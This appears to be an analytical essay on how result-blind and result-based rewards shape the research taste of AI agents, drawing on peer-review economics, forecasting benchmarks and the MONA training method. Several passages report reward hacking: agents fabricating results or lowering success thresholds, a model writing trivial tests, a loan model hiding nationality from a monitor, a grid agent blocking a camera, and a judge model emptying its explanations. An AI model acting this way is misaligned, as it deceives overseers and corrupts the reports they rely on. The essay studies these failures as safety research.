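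A result-blind reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either kind of hypothesis. If it starts with an even mixture, training leaves the mixture unchanged on average, and 100 tests produce about 6 successes. A result-based reward is five times as large on average for a data hypothesis, so the agent shifts towards data hypotheses and approaches 10 successes per 100 tests.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives 137 tests of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. About 14 of the data hypotheses and 3 of the architecture hypotheses would be expected to succeed. Training doesn't have to wait for statistical significance, because every result changes the model slightly. After just 20 tests of each kind, the data hypotheses would have more successes 77% of the time, the same number 17% of the time and fewer 6% of the time.

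Real tests also produce errors. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 12.5% of data tests and 6.5% of architecture tests come out positive, and it takes about 370 tests of each kind to detect the difference.

Dishonest reports do much more damage. If the agent reports half of its failures as successes, the apparent success rates become 55% and 51%, and telling them apart takes about 2,400 tests of each kind. If it reports all of its failures as successes, no number of tests can tell them apart. So a result-based reward can teach taste only when somebody checks the results.

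Whether a few hundred tests are feasible depends on the field. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and had each model propose five small experiments per paper, once alone and once as a team of agents. Before any experiment ran, the agent set a threshold for each result, gave a probability of passing it, and ranked the five experiments by how much they deserved to be pursued. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank. The median experiment took 12 minutes, and five cost about $15 in total when a single agent made the proposals. At that price, 280 tests would cost less than $900. In medicine, that many tests is not feasible, since Kaplan and Irvin's sample of large heart trials contained only 55.

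A result-based reward also needs a definition of success, and the agent may supply it. In four of Kanke's cases, agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three model reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three of the agents had set their threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 points and failed. A reward for passing would have taught these agents to set lower thresholds rather than to choose better hypotheses.

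### Learning from results without a reward for them

The premise that the reward shapes the agent's choices leaves out other ways of learning. A developer can train a model to predict experimental results without rewarding it for positive ones, or let it keep notes.

There is evidence that both help. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) compared models that had first learnt by imitating experts with models that had also learnt, without rewards, from the consequences of their own actions. In one version, the model learnt to predict what its actions would lead to. All the models were then trained with the same reinforcement learning on three benchmarks, including a simulated shopping site, and those with early experience ended with higher scores. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. The agent scored 43.0 when it kept its files and past feedback throughout,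 compared with 36.1 when it spent the same time on separate attempts, each starting from scratch.

But an agent can know which hypotheses succeed and still not choose them. A scientist may know that a funding committee's favourite topic rarely produces anything and still apply for a grant on it. In both studies the agent also had a reward or score that indicated which outcomes were better, so neither shows what happens when the reward conflicts with what the agent knows.

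Kanke's results suggest that predicting and choosing are partly separate skills. The agents' forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened) of 0.192, which was better than the 0.240 for a forecast that gave every experiment the same chance. The agents did less well at choosing experiments. Three model auditors, who had seen the results, ranked the five experiments in each set by research value. The agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick, but this was only 3 percentage points better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first (confidence interval −8 to 15). The agents' first choices passed their thresholds in 47% of sets and their last choices in 29%, so the agents leaned towards experiments that were likely to succeed. Those experiments are not necessarily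 the most valuable, as the earlier example of three hypotheses showed.

These findings are limited because the agents knew that every experiment would run, so they had little at stake in the ranking. Models also made all the judgements of value, and Kanke did not train the agents with either kind of reward.

The objection works best when the judge has no preference between kinds of hypothesis. In the example with data and architecture hypotheses, an agent with good notes could notice that the data hypotheses succeed more often and switch to them without losing any reward. An instruction to choose what is most likely to work might be enough to make it switch. But if the judge slightly preferred architecture, scoring it 1.1 against 1.0 for data, training would push the agent towards architecture whatever its notes contained. The premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it holds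 when the judge has a mistaken preference.

Developers can also influence an agent's choices without any reward. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a system for research on four-legged robots that keeps the agent honest with experiment records that nobody can change. A separate database of one researcher's preferences suggests what to study. The system ran with and without this database across eleven lines of research, and the agents disproved about three quarters of their own hypotheses in both versions. The database broadened the search and contributed some successful designs, but it did not raise scores overall, and the version without it produced the best of the trained robot controllers. In this one comparison, the researcher's taste changed what the agents studied without making them more successful.

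### A judge that learns from earlier studies

The derivation assumed that the judge's scores stay fixed. If the developer retrains the judge on the results of past studies, its scores, and therefore the agent's training, will reflect those results. After a few hundred studies, the judge could learn to score data hypotheses above architecture hypotheses. The reward for each new study would still be result-blind, because the judge would set it before the study produced results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports an early version of this approach, in which a judge learns from signals such as citations and another model then learns to propose ideas.

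This is a serious objection to the second premise, which is strictly true only of a judge that never learns from results. But a judge that learns from the agent's own reports brings back part of the original problem, because an agent that exaggerates its successes with architecture will raise the judge's future scores for architecture. The agent gains from misleading the judge if training adds up rewards over a whole series of studies, but not if its reward for each study excludes what it earns from later ones.

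Even without any such incentive, accidental overclaiming would introduce errors into the judge's training data. The developer would therefore need to train the judge on independent re-runs, or on results from researchers whose reward doesn't depend on the judge's scores. The information would also arrive late, sometimes by several years for citations.

### What the judge may already know

The argument fails if the judge's scores already reflect what the agent would learn from the results. A judge that could predict from the proposals that data hypotheses succeed five times as often would score them higher from the beginning, and the agent would lose nothing by never being rewarded for results.

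The result of an informative experiment must contain something the judge doesn't know, but that alone doesn't defeat this objection. A judge might not know a result because the judge missed a pattern, or because the result depends on chance or on details that no proposal could reveal. An agent can learn only from the patterns. If the judge correctly gives each of a hundred hypotheses a 10% chance and nothing in the proposals distinguishes the ten that will succeed, the results will not improve anyone's taste.

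So the third premise needs to be more specific. The results must contain a pattern that the judge has missed and that also applies to hypotheses the agent has not yet tested. This is more likely in a field with many similar experiments, such as adjusting how a model is trained, than in one where every question is new.

Kanke tested how well today's judges predict results by asking the same six models to forecast them from only the original paper and the proposals. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.179, slightly better than the proposing agents' 0.192 but far from the perfect score of 0. The judges therefore failed to predict much of the outcome, but the score doesn't measure how much of what they missed anyone could have learnt to predict.

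### Taste from reading

The last premise is that taste requires information from results. But the existing text that a language model learns from in pretraining already includes an enormous number of results, as well as reviews, textbooks and arguments about which research programmes failed and why. The model might therefore already have good taste, in which case the reward would only need to avoid damaging it.

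Kanke's agents did have some taste. The auditors and novelty judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, including about three in five of those from the four larger models. But only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that the reviewers thought few researchers would have listed. 44% of all the experiments matched obvious follow-ups that models had listed from the paper alone. For a paper on faster text generation, all eight sets of proposals from the larger models began with the same check of an argument in the appendix.

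This looks like the taste of a competent reader who knows what the field would do next. A judge trained on the same literature will probably approve of the same ideas and have the same blind spots, so result-blind training would do little to correct them. The literature is also biased towards positive results. A model that learnt success rates from ordinary psychology articles, where the results supported 96% of first hypotheses, would predict that almost every hypothesis will be supported.

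Silver and Sutton make a similar point about inherited assumptions. They suggest that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and would have needed to interact with the world to discover the mistake. Their best evidence that experience can go beyond human examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. But this is a very favourable case because the checker is extremely hard to fool and each attempt takes little time. AlphaProof shows that results can teach an agent how to solve problems, which is different from learning which problems are worth solving.

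These objections narrow the argument's conclusion. A result-blind reward cannot correct a mistake that the judge and the agent share, unless someone uses results to improve the judge or gives the agent another incentive to act on them. The reward can still preserve the agent's existing taste and teach it any knowledge the judge has that it lacks.

### Process supervision and MONA

AI safety researchers have debated the same trade-off in more general terms. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, distinguished between supervising an AI system's outcomes and supervising its process. Supervising outcomes means adjusting the whole system according to how good its final results are, while supervising process means breaking the task into steps that people can understand and judging whether each step is sensible.

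One of their examples is a business adviser. Outcome supervision trains the system to make decisions that look good in hindsight, as measured by profits or another long-term metric. Process supervision trains it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them. They also describe a compromise that uses predicted long-term results only to choose between options that look about equally good in advance. For a research agent, this would mean using predicted results to break ties between proposals with the same score, which is the situation in the example with data and architecture hypotheses.

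Ought preferred training on process because a model can't learn to game an outcome measure that its training doesn't use, and because outcomes for some tasks, such as long-range forecasting and theoretical research, arrive too late or not at all. A result-blind reward gives up very little on those tasks, because they offer few results to learn from. But Stuhlmüller and Byun also admitted that training on outcomes could almost always improve performance on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained from end to end had replaced more structured ones.

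Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. In situation *s*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + V(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward and V(*s*′) is the total reward it can expect from the next situation onwards. MONA removes V and replaces it with approval from an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be without observing what happens next. The agent maximises

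*r*(*s*, *a*) + A(*s*, *a*).

If the action is to propose a study, the approval A corresponds to the score a judge gives the proposal in advance, and the later result no longer affects the reward for the proposal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a proposal sound better than it is. MONA also can't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. If the reward for writing a report depends on the result it contains, the agent can still increase its reward by fabricating that result.

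Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned some reward for tests that were valid and correct, and more for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learnt to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs. A research agent that designs its own experiments could exploit a result-based reward in the same way, by designing tests that its hypotheses are almost certain to pass.

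In another setting, the model summarised each loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learnt to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

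The last environment was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learnt to block the camera and push in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

In a further experiment with the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its score as the approval, instead of asking an overseer for an opinion. The hidden signals returned because the model learnt to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. This matters for the choice between result-blind and result-based rewards, because making approval depend on the actual result gave the agent a reason to manipulate it.

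Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players first took it for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it, and an agent trained on that approval would not have learnt to play it. The scientific equivalent is a correct hypothesis that every expert dismisses. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when developers could still mostly detect and correct reward hacking. They intended it for later systems whose strategies people could no longer evaluate.

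How much result-blind rewards limit an agent depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible policy. They also prove that if the approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will perform at least as well as that expert. A judge may recognise a good hypothesis that it would never have thought of, so an agent that searches widely can propose better studies than its judge could. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest strengthening the overseer with prediction markets or whole research projects. A developer could do this for some proposals during training, although a stronger predictor might also foresee the rewards of a hack and approve it.

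There is little evidence yet on how well the method works when the overseer has to learn what to approve. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the grid with the camera. In the original data, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two trained classifiers, which estimated the probabilities of intended behaviour and of hacking. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. This could mean that learned approval is safe but doesn't teach the task well. However, Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, so they may not have had time to learn.

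## How review before and after the results favours different questions

Funders judge human scientists' proposals before anyone knows the results, and journals usually judge the finished papers afterwards. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which the two kinds of review lead researchers to different questions, even when every reviewer reasons perfectly and every result is reported honestly.

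### Whose predictions and whose beliefs

Gross and Bergstrom start from the premise that a study is valuable if it changes what scientists believe. Growing confidence in a leading theory counts, and so does its collapse. The value of an experiment is the sum, over its possible outcomes *y*, of

(probability of *y*) × (value of the belief shift that *y* causes).

This leaves open who estimates the probabilities and whose beliefs shift. Let *f*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that person *i* gives to outcome *y*, and *b*ᵢ(*y*) the value of the resulting shift in that person's beliefs. A bar marks the average over the whole field, from which the reviewers also come. Gross and Bergstrom distinguish four values:

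| Who values the experiment | Whose probabilities | Whose beliefs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investigator who is only curious | Her own | Her own | Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*) × *b*ᵢ(*y*) |
| An investigator who wants to publish | Her own | The field's | Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*) × *b̄*(*y*) |
| Reviewers who care about their own learning | Each reviewer's | The same reviewer's | Average over reviewers *j* of Σ *f*ⱼ(*y*) × *b*ⱼ(*y*) |
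| Reviewers who care about the field's learning | The reviewers' | The field's | Σ *f̄*(*y*) × *b̄*(*y*) |

Their example is a test that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In an imaginary field, 70% of the scientists are practically certain there is none and 30% are equally certain there is. Learning the answer is worth 1 to anyone who has to change their mind and 0 to everyone else.

A curious investigator values the test at 0, because she expects it to confirm what she already thinks. If she wants to publish, she values it by the share of colleagues she expects the result to surprise. If she is sure there is no life, she expects to change the minds of 30% of the field, so she values the test at 0.3, and if she is sure there is life, she values it at 0.7.

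Reviewers who care only about their own learning value the test at 0, since each also expects to be proved right. If they care about the field's learning, 70% of them value it at 0.3 and 30% at 0.7, for an average of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A funder could therefore reject a test that would end the controversy because it asked reviewers how much they themselves expected to learn.

### The advantage of disagreeing with the field

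Most scientists are less certain than this, so Gross and Bergstrom need a way to value smaller shifts. Their numerical example uses the Brier score, under which a shift in the probability of a true-or-false claim from *a* to *b* is worth (*b* − *a*)².

They first consider a "lone wolf", an investigator who disagrees with an otherwise unanimous field. Suppose she is certain that a claim is true and can test it with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Gross and Bergstrom use a continuous measurement, but this simpler test shows the same pattern. If her colleagues give the claim a probability of 20%, a positive result raises that to 80%, a shift worth 0.36. A negative result lowers it to 5%, a shift worth about 0.02. She expects a positive result 80% of the time, so she values the experiment at 0.29. Her colleagues expect a positive result only 20% of the time, so as reviewers they value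 the same experiment at 0.09.

| Field's probability for the claim | Value to the investigator, if she is paid after the result | Value to reviewers in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 |

An investigator who wants to publish prefers the claim that her colleagues doubt, but one who needs a grant has to propose the claim that they think is about as likely to be true as false. Neither route favours the claim that the field gives a 1% chance of being true, because even a positive result would raise that chance to only 14%, and the field would mostly dismiss the result as a fluke. Gross and Bergstrom suggest this may be why research on a question often stops once a consensus forms, even if some reasonable doubt remains.

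Their main result is visible in the formulas. The investigator's own probabilities *f*ᵢ(*y*) affect which study she expects to be rewarded for when reviewers judge finished studies, but they drop out when reviewers judge proposals. She can therefore benefit from believing something others don't only if the review comes after the results.

Real investigators mostly agree with their field, so Gross and Bergstrom also ran a simulation. They split the field on each question into a majority and a minority camp, gave each camp random beliefs, and drew the investigator's belief from one of the two. Each of 50 investigators then sampled 15 candidate questions and pursued the most promising. Those who wanted to publish chose questions where opinions varied widely and the field was somewhat sceptical of the claim they favoured. Those who needed a grant from reviewers who cared about what they themselves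 would learn chose questions where nearly everyone was undecided. When the reviewers cared about what the field would learn, investigators proposed mildly controversial questions that divided the field into two camps of similar weight.

Gross and Bergstrom prove that the difference between the two kinds of reviewer holds for any conclusive experiment. If every member of a field gives a claim a 50% probability, both kinds of reviewer value a conclusive test at 0.25. If half give it 10% and half give it 90%, the average is still 50%, but reviewers who care about their own learning value the test at only 0.09, while those who care about the field's learning value it at 0.41. Gross and Bergstrom suspect that reviewers judge by their own learning when a proposal is far from their speciality, because they don't know what the specialists disagree about. An advance judge for research agents could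 make the same mistake unless it is instructed to consider what the field would learn.

### How cautious advance review is in practice

Gross and Bergstrom expect Registered Reports to favour cautious experiments for the same reason that grant review does. They call their approach "positive, not normative", meaning they predict what each kind of review encourages without judging which is better for science. They limit the prediction to questions of similar importance. An unlikely but credible treatment for COVID-19, for example, could be well worth testing because so much depended on it.

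Soderberg and colleagues found no clear difference in novelty between Registered Reports and ordinary articles. This doesn't settle whether the two formats favour different questions, because a question can be new even when the investigator and her field agree on the likely answer.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) also cites an experiment on grant proposals, in which Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* reproduces the abstract of a study by Azoulay and Greenblatt, who analysed the renewal of more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2015. The agency renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates on all four of their measures of risk, which included disruptiveness and departure from the investigator's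 earlier work. However, a renewal is only partly advance review, since the reviewers can see what the first grant produced.

Caution may also have causes other than the timing of review. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers review empirical work suggesting that funding is biased against risky science. The causes they discuss include pressure for quick results and the widespread use of citation statistics. Both involve judging results, so funders who use them can make scientists more cautious through rewards given after the results are known.

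Another cause is that agencies typically take a simple average of reviewers' scores, which hurts a proposal that some reviewers love and others dislike. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked active biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects and found that they preferred those on which reviewers disagreed. The researchers with the most expertise on a proposal liked disagreement more than the others did. The economists estimate that following these preferences would change the funding decision for 10% of projects. An advance judge made up of several models could keep the spread of their scores as well as the average, which would remove some of the caution without waiting for results.

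Rewards given after the results are known do not always favour risk either. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), a study of biomedicine and chemistry, found that scientists avoid most opportunities for risky work but still take more risk than they would if they only wanted to maximise citations. Risky strategies were more common than usual in the most cited articles and in the work of prizewinners. This suggests that risky work is worthwhile mainly when the reward for exceptional success is very large.

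### When it makes sense to select by result

Journals might adopt advance review to get a more honest record, even if it makes science more cautious. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, examine what journals would give up by doing so. In their model, a study matters because it can change a public decision, and publishing it uses some of readers' limited attention. If the public won't introduce a job-training programme without new evidence, a study showing that the programme fails changes nothing. The journal therefore serves the public best by publishing only estimates favourable enough to change the decision. For a decision that can go either way, such as raising or lowering a tax rate, it should publish estimates far enough above or below what people already expected.

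Selecting papers by their results makes published findings less credible. Frankel and Kasy prove that if the chance of publication depends at all on the estimate, published estimates are biased. Suppose the true effect is zero and a journal publishes only results significant at the 5% level. Then none of the published 95% confidence intervals will contain zero. For readers to be able to take published statistics at face value, the journal can select only on a study's design, and the best it can do is favour precise studies.

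Frankel and Kasy also describe cases in which null results deserve publication. Publishing a precise null result can stop a noisy later study from misleading people. This benefit is largest when the later evidence is moderately reliable, because people would ignore very poor evidence and wouldn't be misled by very good evidence. If the journal's aim is to publish estimates close to the truth, the rule can reverse and favour unsurprising results.

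*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) gives a more sceptical view of selection. In every case it models, publishing more negative results makes a field less likely to accept a false claim as fact. The disagreement is partly about the attention that publications take up. Frankel and Kasy agree that publishing everything would be best if it took up no attention.

Their main model ignores how researchers respond to the rule. In Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, researchers can exaggerate their findings, but doing so has a downside for them, such as a risk to their reputation. A journal could remove the incentive to exaggerate by judging only the study's design, but it would then publish many results that affect nobody's decisions. In this model, the journal does better by raising the threshold for certain publication and publishing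 some results just below it at random, even though some researchers still exaggerate a little.

This argument against result-blind publication does not directly apply to result-blind training. A journal rewards authors with readers' attention, so it cannot reward a sound null result without also asking people to read it. But a developer can give an agent full reward for a null result, store the report in a database, and show people only the findings that would change a decision. Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, considers a related reform for human researchers, a publication system whose parts serve different functions.

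### Rewarding effort and risk together

The 2021 model deals with beliefs and ignores how hard researchers work. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) adds effort and the need to make a living. The scientific community can see what researchers publish, but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took, so it can't tell whether a project failed because the investigator took a risk or because they didn't work hard enough. To encourage effort, the community has to give larger rewards to researchers who publish than to those who don't, but this also penalises those who took a risk and were unlucky. It could compensate with very large rewards for major discoveries, but then researchers' livelihoods would depend heavily on luck.

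In their numerical example, effort *e* and risk *r* both range from 0 to 1. A project produces a publishable result with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and the average value of a publishable result is *r*. The expected scientific value is therefore

*e* × *r* × (1 − *r*),

which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at full effort and *r* = 1/2. Researchers dislike effort and uncertain income, so the reward system they would choose for themselves produces only 0.203, about a fifth less. A planner who put scientific progress first could reach 0.25 but would leave the researchers worse off.

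If the community can observe effort, it can give the same reward to everyone who does the agreed work, whatever they find. It then no longer needs to discourage risk, even if it can't observe the risk itself. This is essentially a flat result-blind reward. In the 2024 model, such a reward can therefore make risk more attractive, whereas in the 2021 model, advance review makes it less attractive. The two models are about different risks. A guaranteed reward protects a researcher from an unlucky result, but it doesn't help her persuade reviewers who think her hypothesis is wrong. Gross and Bergstrom point out that Registered Reports may have both effects.

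In both the example and the general model, riskier projects produce more valuable results when they succeed. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry notes that this is a long-standing assumption about science and isn't sure it is true.

### Which assumptions hold for research agents

Gross and Bergstrom modelled people, so applying their results to agents is an inference. Their assumption that researchers need to protect a livelihood fits agents worst. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer steady rewards. In the 2024 example, a researcher whose pay equalled the value of her own results would choose a risk of 1/3, because Gross and Bergstrom assume that each extra unit of pay matters less to her than the one before. An agent maximising its average reward under the same scheme would choose 1/2, the best level for science.

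This works only if the reward grows with the value of the finding. With a fixed reward for each publishable result, the agent would maximise *e*(1 − *r*) and take no risks, reliably producing worthless results. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) reports a similar pattern in simulated communities, where selection is more likely to favour risk-taking when risky successes bring larger rewards. Limited training can also make an agent cautious, because it may give up on long shots, such as hypothesis C in the earlier example, before it has seen one succeed.

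The assumption that effort is observable fits agents better than people, because a developer can log every command an agent runs. But flat pay leaves the researcher in the 2024 model indifferent between levels of risk, so the good outcome depends on her choosing the level the community wants. Training with a flat reward doesn't push an agent towards that level, so the agent would tend to keep whatever attitude to risk it already had.

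If the agent and the judge are copies of one model, they will start with much the same beliefs, so the agent may have little private knowledge to exploit at first. Kanke's proposing agents forecast their results no better than the judges did, which gives no sign that they knew more. An agent that has run hundreds of experiments could learn things the judge doesn't know, but it could also change the judge's beliefs before the decision by sharing its pilot data and logs. The 2021 model leaves out this kind of persuasion, so it may overstate the disadvantage of advance review for an agent that keeps good records, though knowledge the agent can't put into words would remain private.

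The 2021 model also treats private beliefs alike whether they are right or wrong, because it covers a single choice. The difference matters in training, which involves many choices. In the earlier example, the investigator who is certain of a claim that her field puts at 20% expects a value of 0.29, but if she is wrong, her study will produce only 0.04 on average. An advance score would be 0.09 in either case, whereas a reward for the actual belief shift would teach an agent, over many studies, which of its disagreements with the field to trust.

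That lesson depends on honest results. Gross and Bergstrom assume researchers report honestly, but a developer can't assume this of AI agents. In the Mars example, an investigator who correctly expects to find no life would earn 0.3 for an honest report and 0.7 for fabricating evidence of life. A developer who rewards surprising the field therefore needs independent re-runs as much as one who rewards positive findings.

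## How well people and models judge research ideas in advance

If a result-blind reward can teach an agent only what the judge already knows about choosing questions, how much the agent misses depends on how good the judge is. A judge may try to predict whether an experiment will succeed, whether the finished work will influence other researchers, or whether experts will like the proposal. These are different skills, because a small change to a training recipe can be almost certain to work but of no interest to other researchers, and experts can like a proposal whose experiment then fails.

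Most studies measure how often a judge picks the better of two proposals, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple model shows what a given accuracy is worth. Suppose that the judge's scores and the true values of the proposals both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. The judge then picks the better of two random proposals with probability

*a* = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

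If an agent drafts many proposals and carries out the one with the highest score, its gain over a random choice is ρ times the gain it would get with a perfect judge. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a ρ of 0.31, so the agent gets a little under a third of the possible gain. At 77% it gets three quarters, and at 53% about a tenth. This calculation probably overstates the gain for research where most of the value comes from rare successes, like hypothesis C in the earlier example, because a judge can rank ordinary proposals well and still miss the exceptional one.

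### Will the experiment succeed?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. They gave 45 pairs from natural language processing (NLP) to 25 researchers in that field, with five researchers for each of five topics. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

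With so few pairs, the panels' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The experts also had little shared opinion to pool. Individuals matched their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, but each person's vote counts towards that majority, and five people tossing coins would match theirs 69% of the time. When Wen and colleagues kept only the best expert on each topic, accuracy rose to 60%, but they picked those experts using the same answers on which they measured accuracy.

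A model did better after training on past results. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and combined it with an agent that searched earlier papers. The system got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Each test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, as did other leading models of the time. Training the model on its own written reasoning didn't help.

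Their scoring rule makes these numbers harder to interpret. The model judged each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the right idea both times. A model that answered at random each time would score 25%, while one that consistently applied an arbitrary preference would score 50%. A score of 51% may therefore reflect a slight ability to pick the right idea. The trained system also beat the experts even though its scoring rule was stricter than theirs.

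The test closest to judging ideas in advance used 35 unpublished ideas, some from an AI agent, that researchers had carried out for another study. The system was 63.6% accurate on them. Published papers are an easier source in one respect, because they leave out many of the ideas that failed. But authors have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with, so a judge trained on published comparisons may partly learn what authors can make look good.

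Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked the narrower question of which of two ideas did better on a particular benchmark. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards and checked the 869 test pairs by hand. They counted an answer as correct only if it was right whichever idea came first.

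| Judge | NLP test pairs | Pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before training | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, best variant on other fields | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5, at high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The trained model was less accurate when the two ideas' scores were closer. It got 71% right when they were about one standard deviation apart and about 85% right when the gap was larger.

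The 77.1% probably overstates how well the small model can forecast. Mule and colleagues divided the ideas from each period between the training and test sets, so the model could learn from methods as recent as those it had to judge. In real use, it would have to predict results that come after everything it has learnt from. A harder test used papers from 2024 onwards in the other fields, which included speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, and there the trained model was no longer clearly ahead of GPT-5. On the test set from Wen and colleagues, the best variant scored 67.5%.

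Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model to explain its choices, but they ran into reward hacking. The model received 3 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one, and up to 1 point for laying out its reasoning and answer in the right format. It stopped writing any reasoning but still received the format points. When they penalised responses shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. Showing the model examples of real reasoning first mostly solved the problem. But under one training method, the explanations still shrank to remarks such as "more recent" about one of the ideas, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

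The predictions stayed accurate, at 71–73%, because the leaderboard fixed the right answer and the model couldn't change it. The explanations had no fixed right answer to be checked against, so a developer who wants to know why a judge prefers one proposal, perhaps to check for a bias, can't rely on reasons that the judge learnt to produce in this way.

Current models can forecast some results even without special training, as Kanke's test of six leading models showed.

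### Will the work have influence?

Most of the evidence on influence comes from the US National Institutes of Health, where panels of scientists score grant applications before the work begins. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) linked the scores of more than 130,000 grants funded from 1980 to 2008 to the publications, citations and patents that followed. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations. The association held after controlling for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so the panels were doing more than rewarding famous names. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* adds that a score 10 points worse was associated with a 19% lower chance of a high-impact publication.

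Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. An agency that can fund only a small share of applications has to choose within this range. The scores correlated with productivity but accounted for only about 1% of its variation, and they distinguished poorly between more and less productive grants.

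The two findings are compatible because citations differ so much between grants that a clear average trend can exist alongside very poor predictions for any single grant. In the bell-curve model, explaining 1% of the variation corresponds to a ρ of 0.1 and an accuracy of 53%. The critics' follow-up, *Research Funding*, cites two smaller studies with similarly weak results, one of more than 400 grant renewals and the other of 1,492 applications. It argues for choosing grants partly by lottery.

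Neither side could measure how well panels separate good proposals from bad ones, because rejected proposals produced no funded work to count. A judge that screens research agents' ideas in advance would see everything the agents propose, including many poor ideas, and rejecting those is easier than ranking the best. So 53% probably underestimates how well such a judge would do.

But the correlation may also not reflect good judgement, because the scientists who score proposals belong to the same community as those who later cite the papers. If the whole community undervalues a kind of work, proposals for it will get poor scores and papers on it will get few citations, so the panels will appear to have judged well.

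### Ratings before and after the work

Reviewers' opinions of a proposal can also change once they see the results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured this for NLP ideas that experts had already rated as written proposals. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 ideas from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the data set, but not the core method. A similar group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

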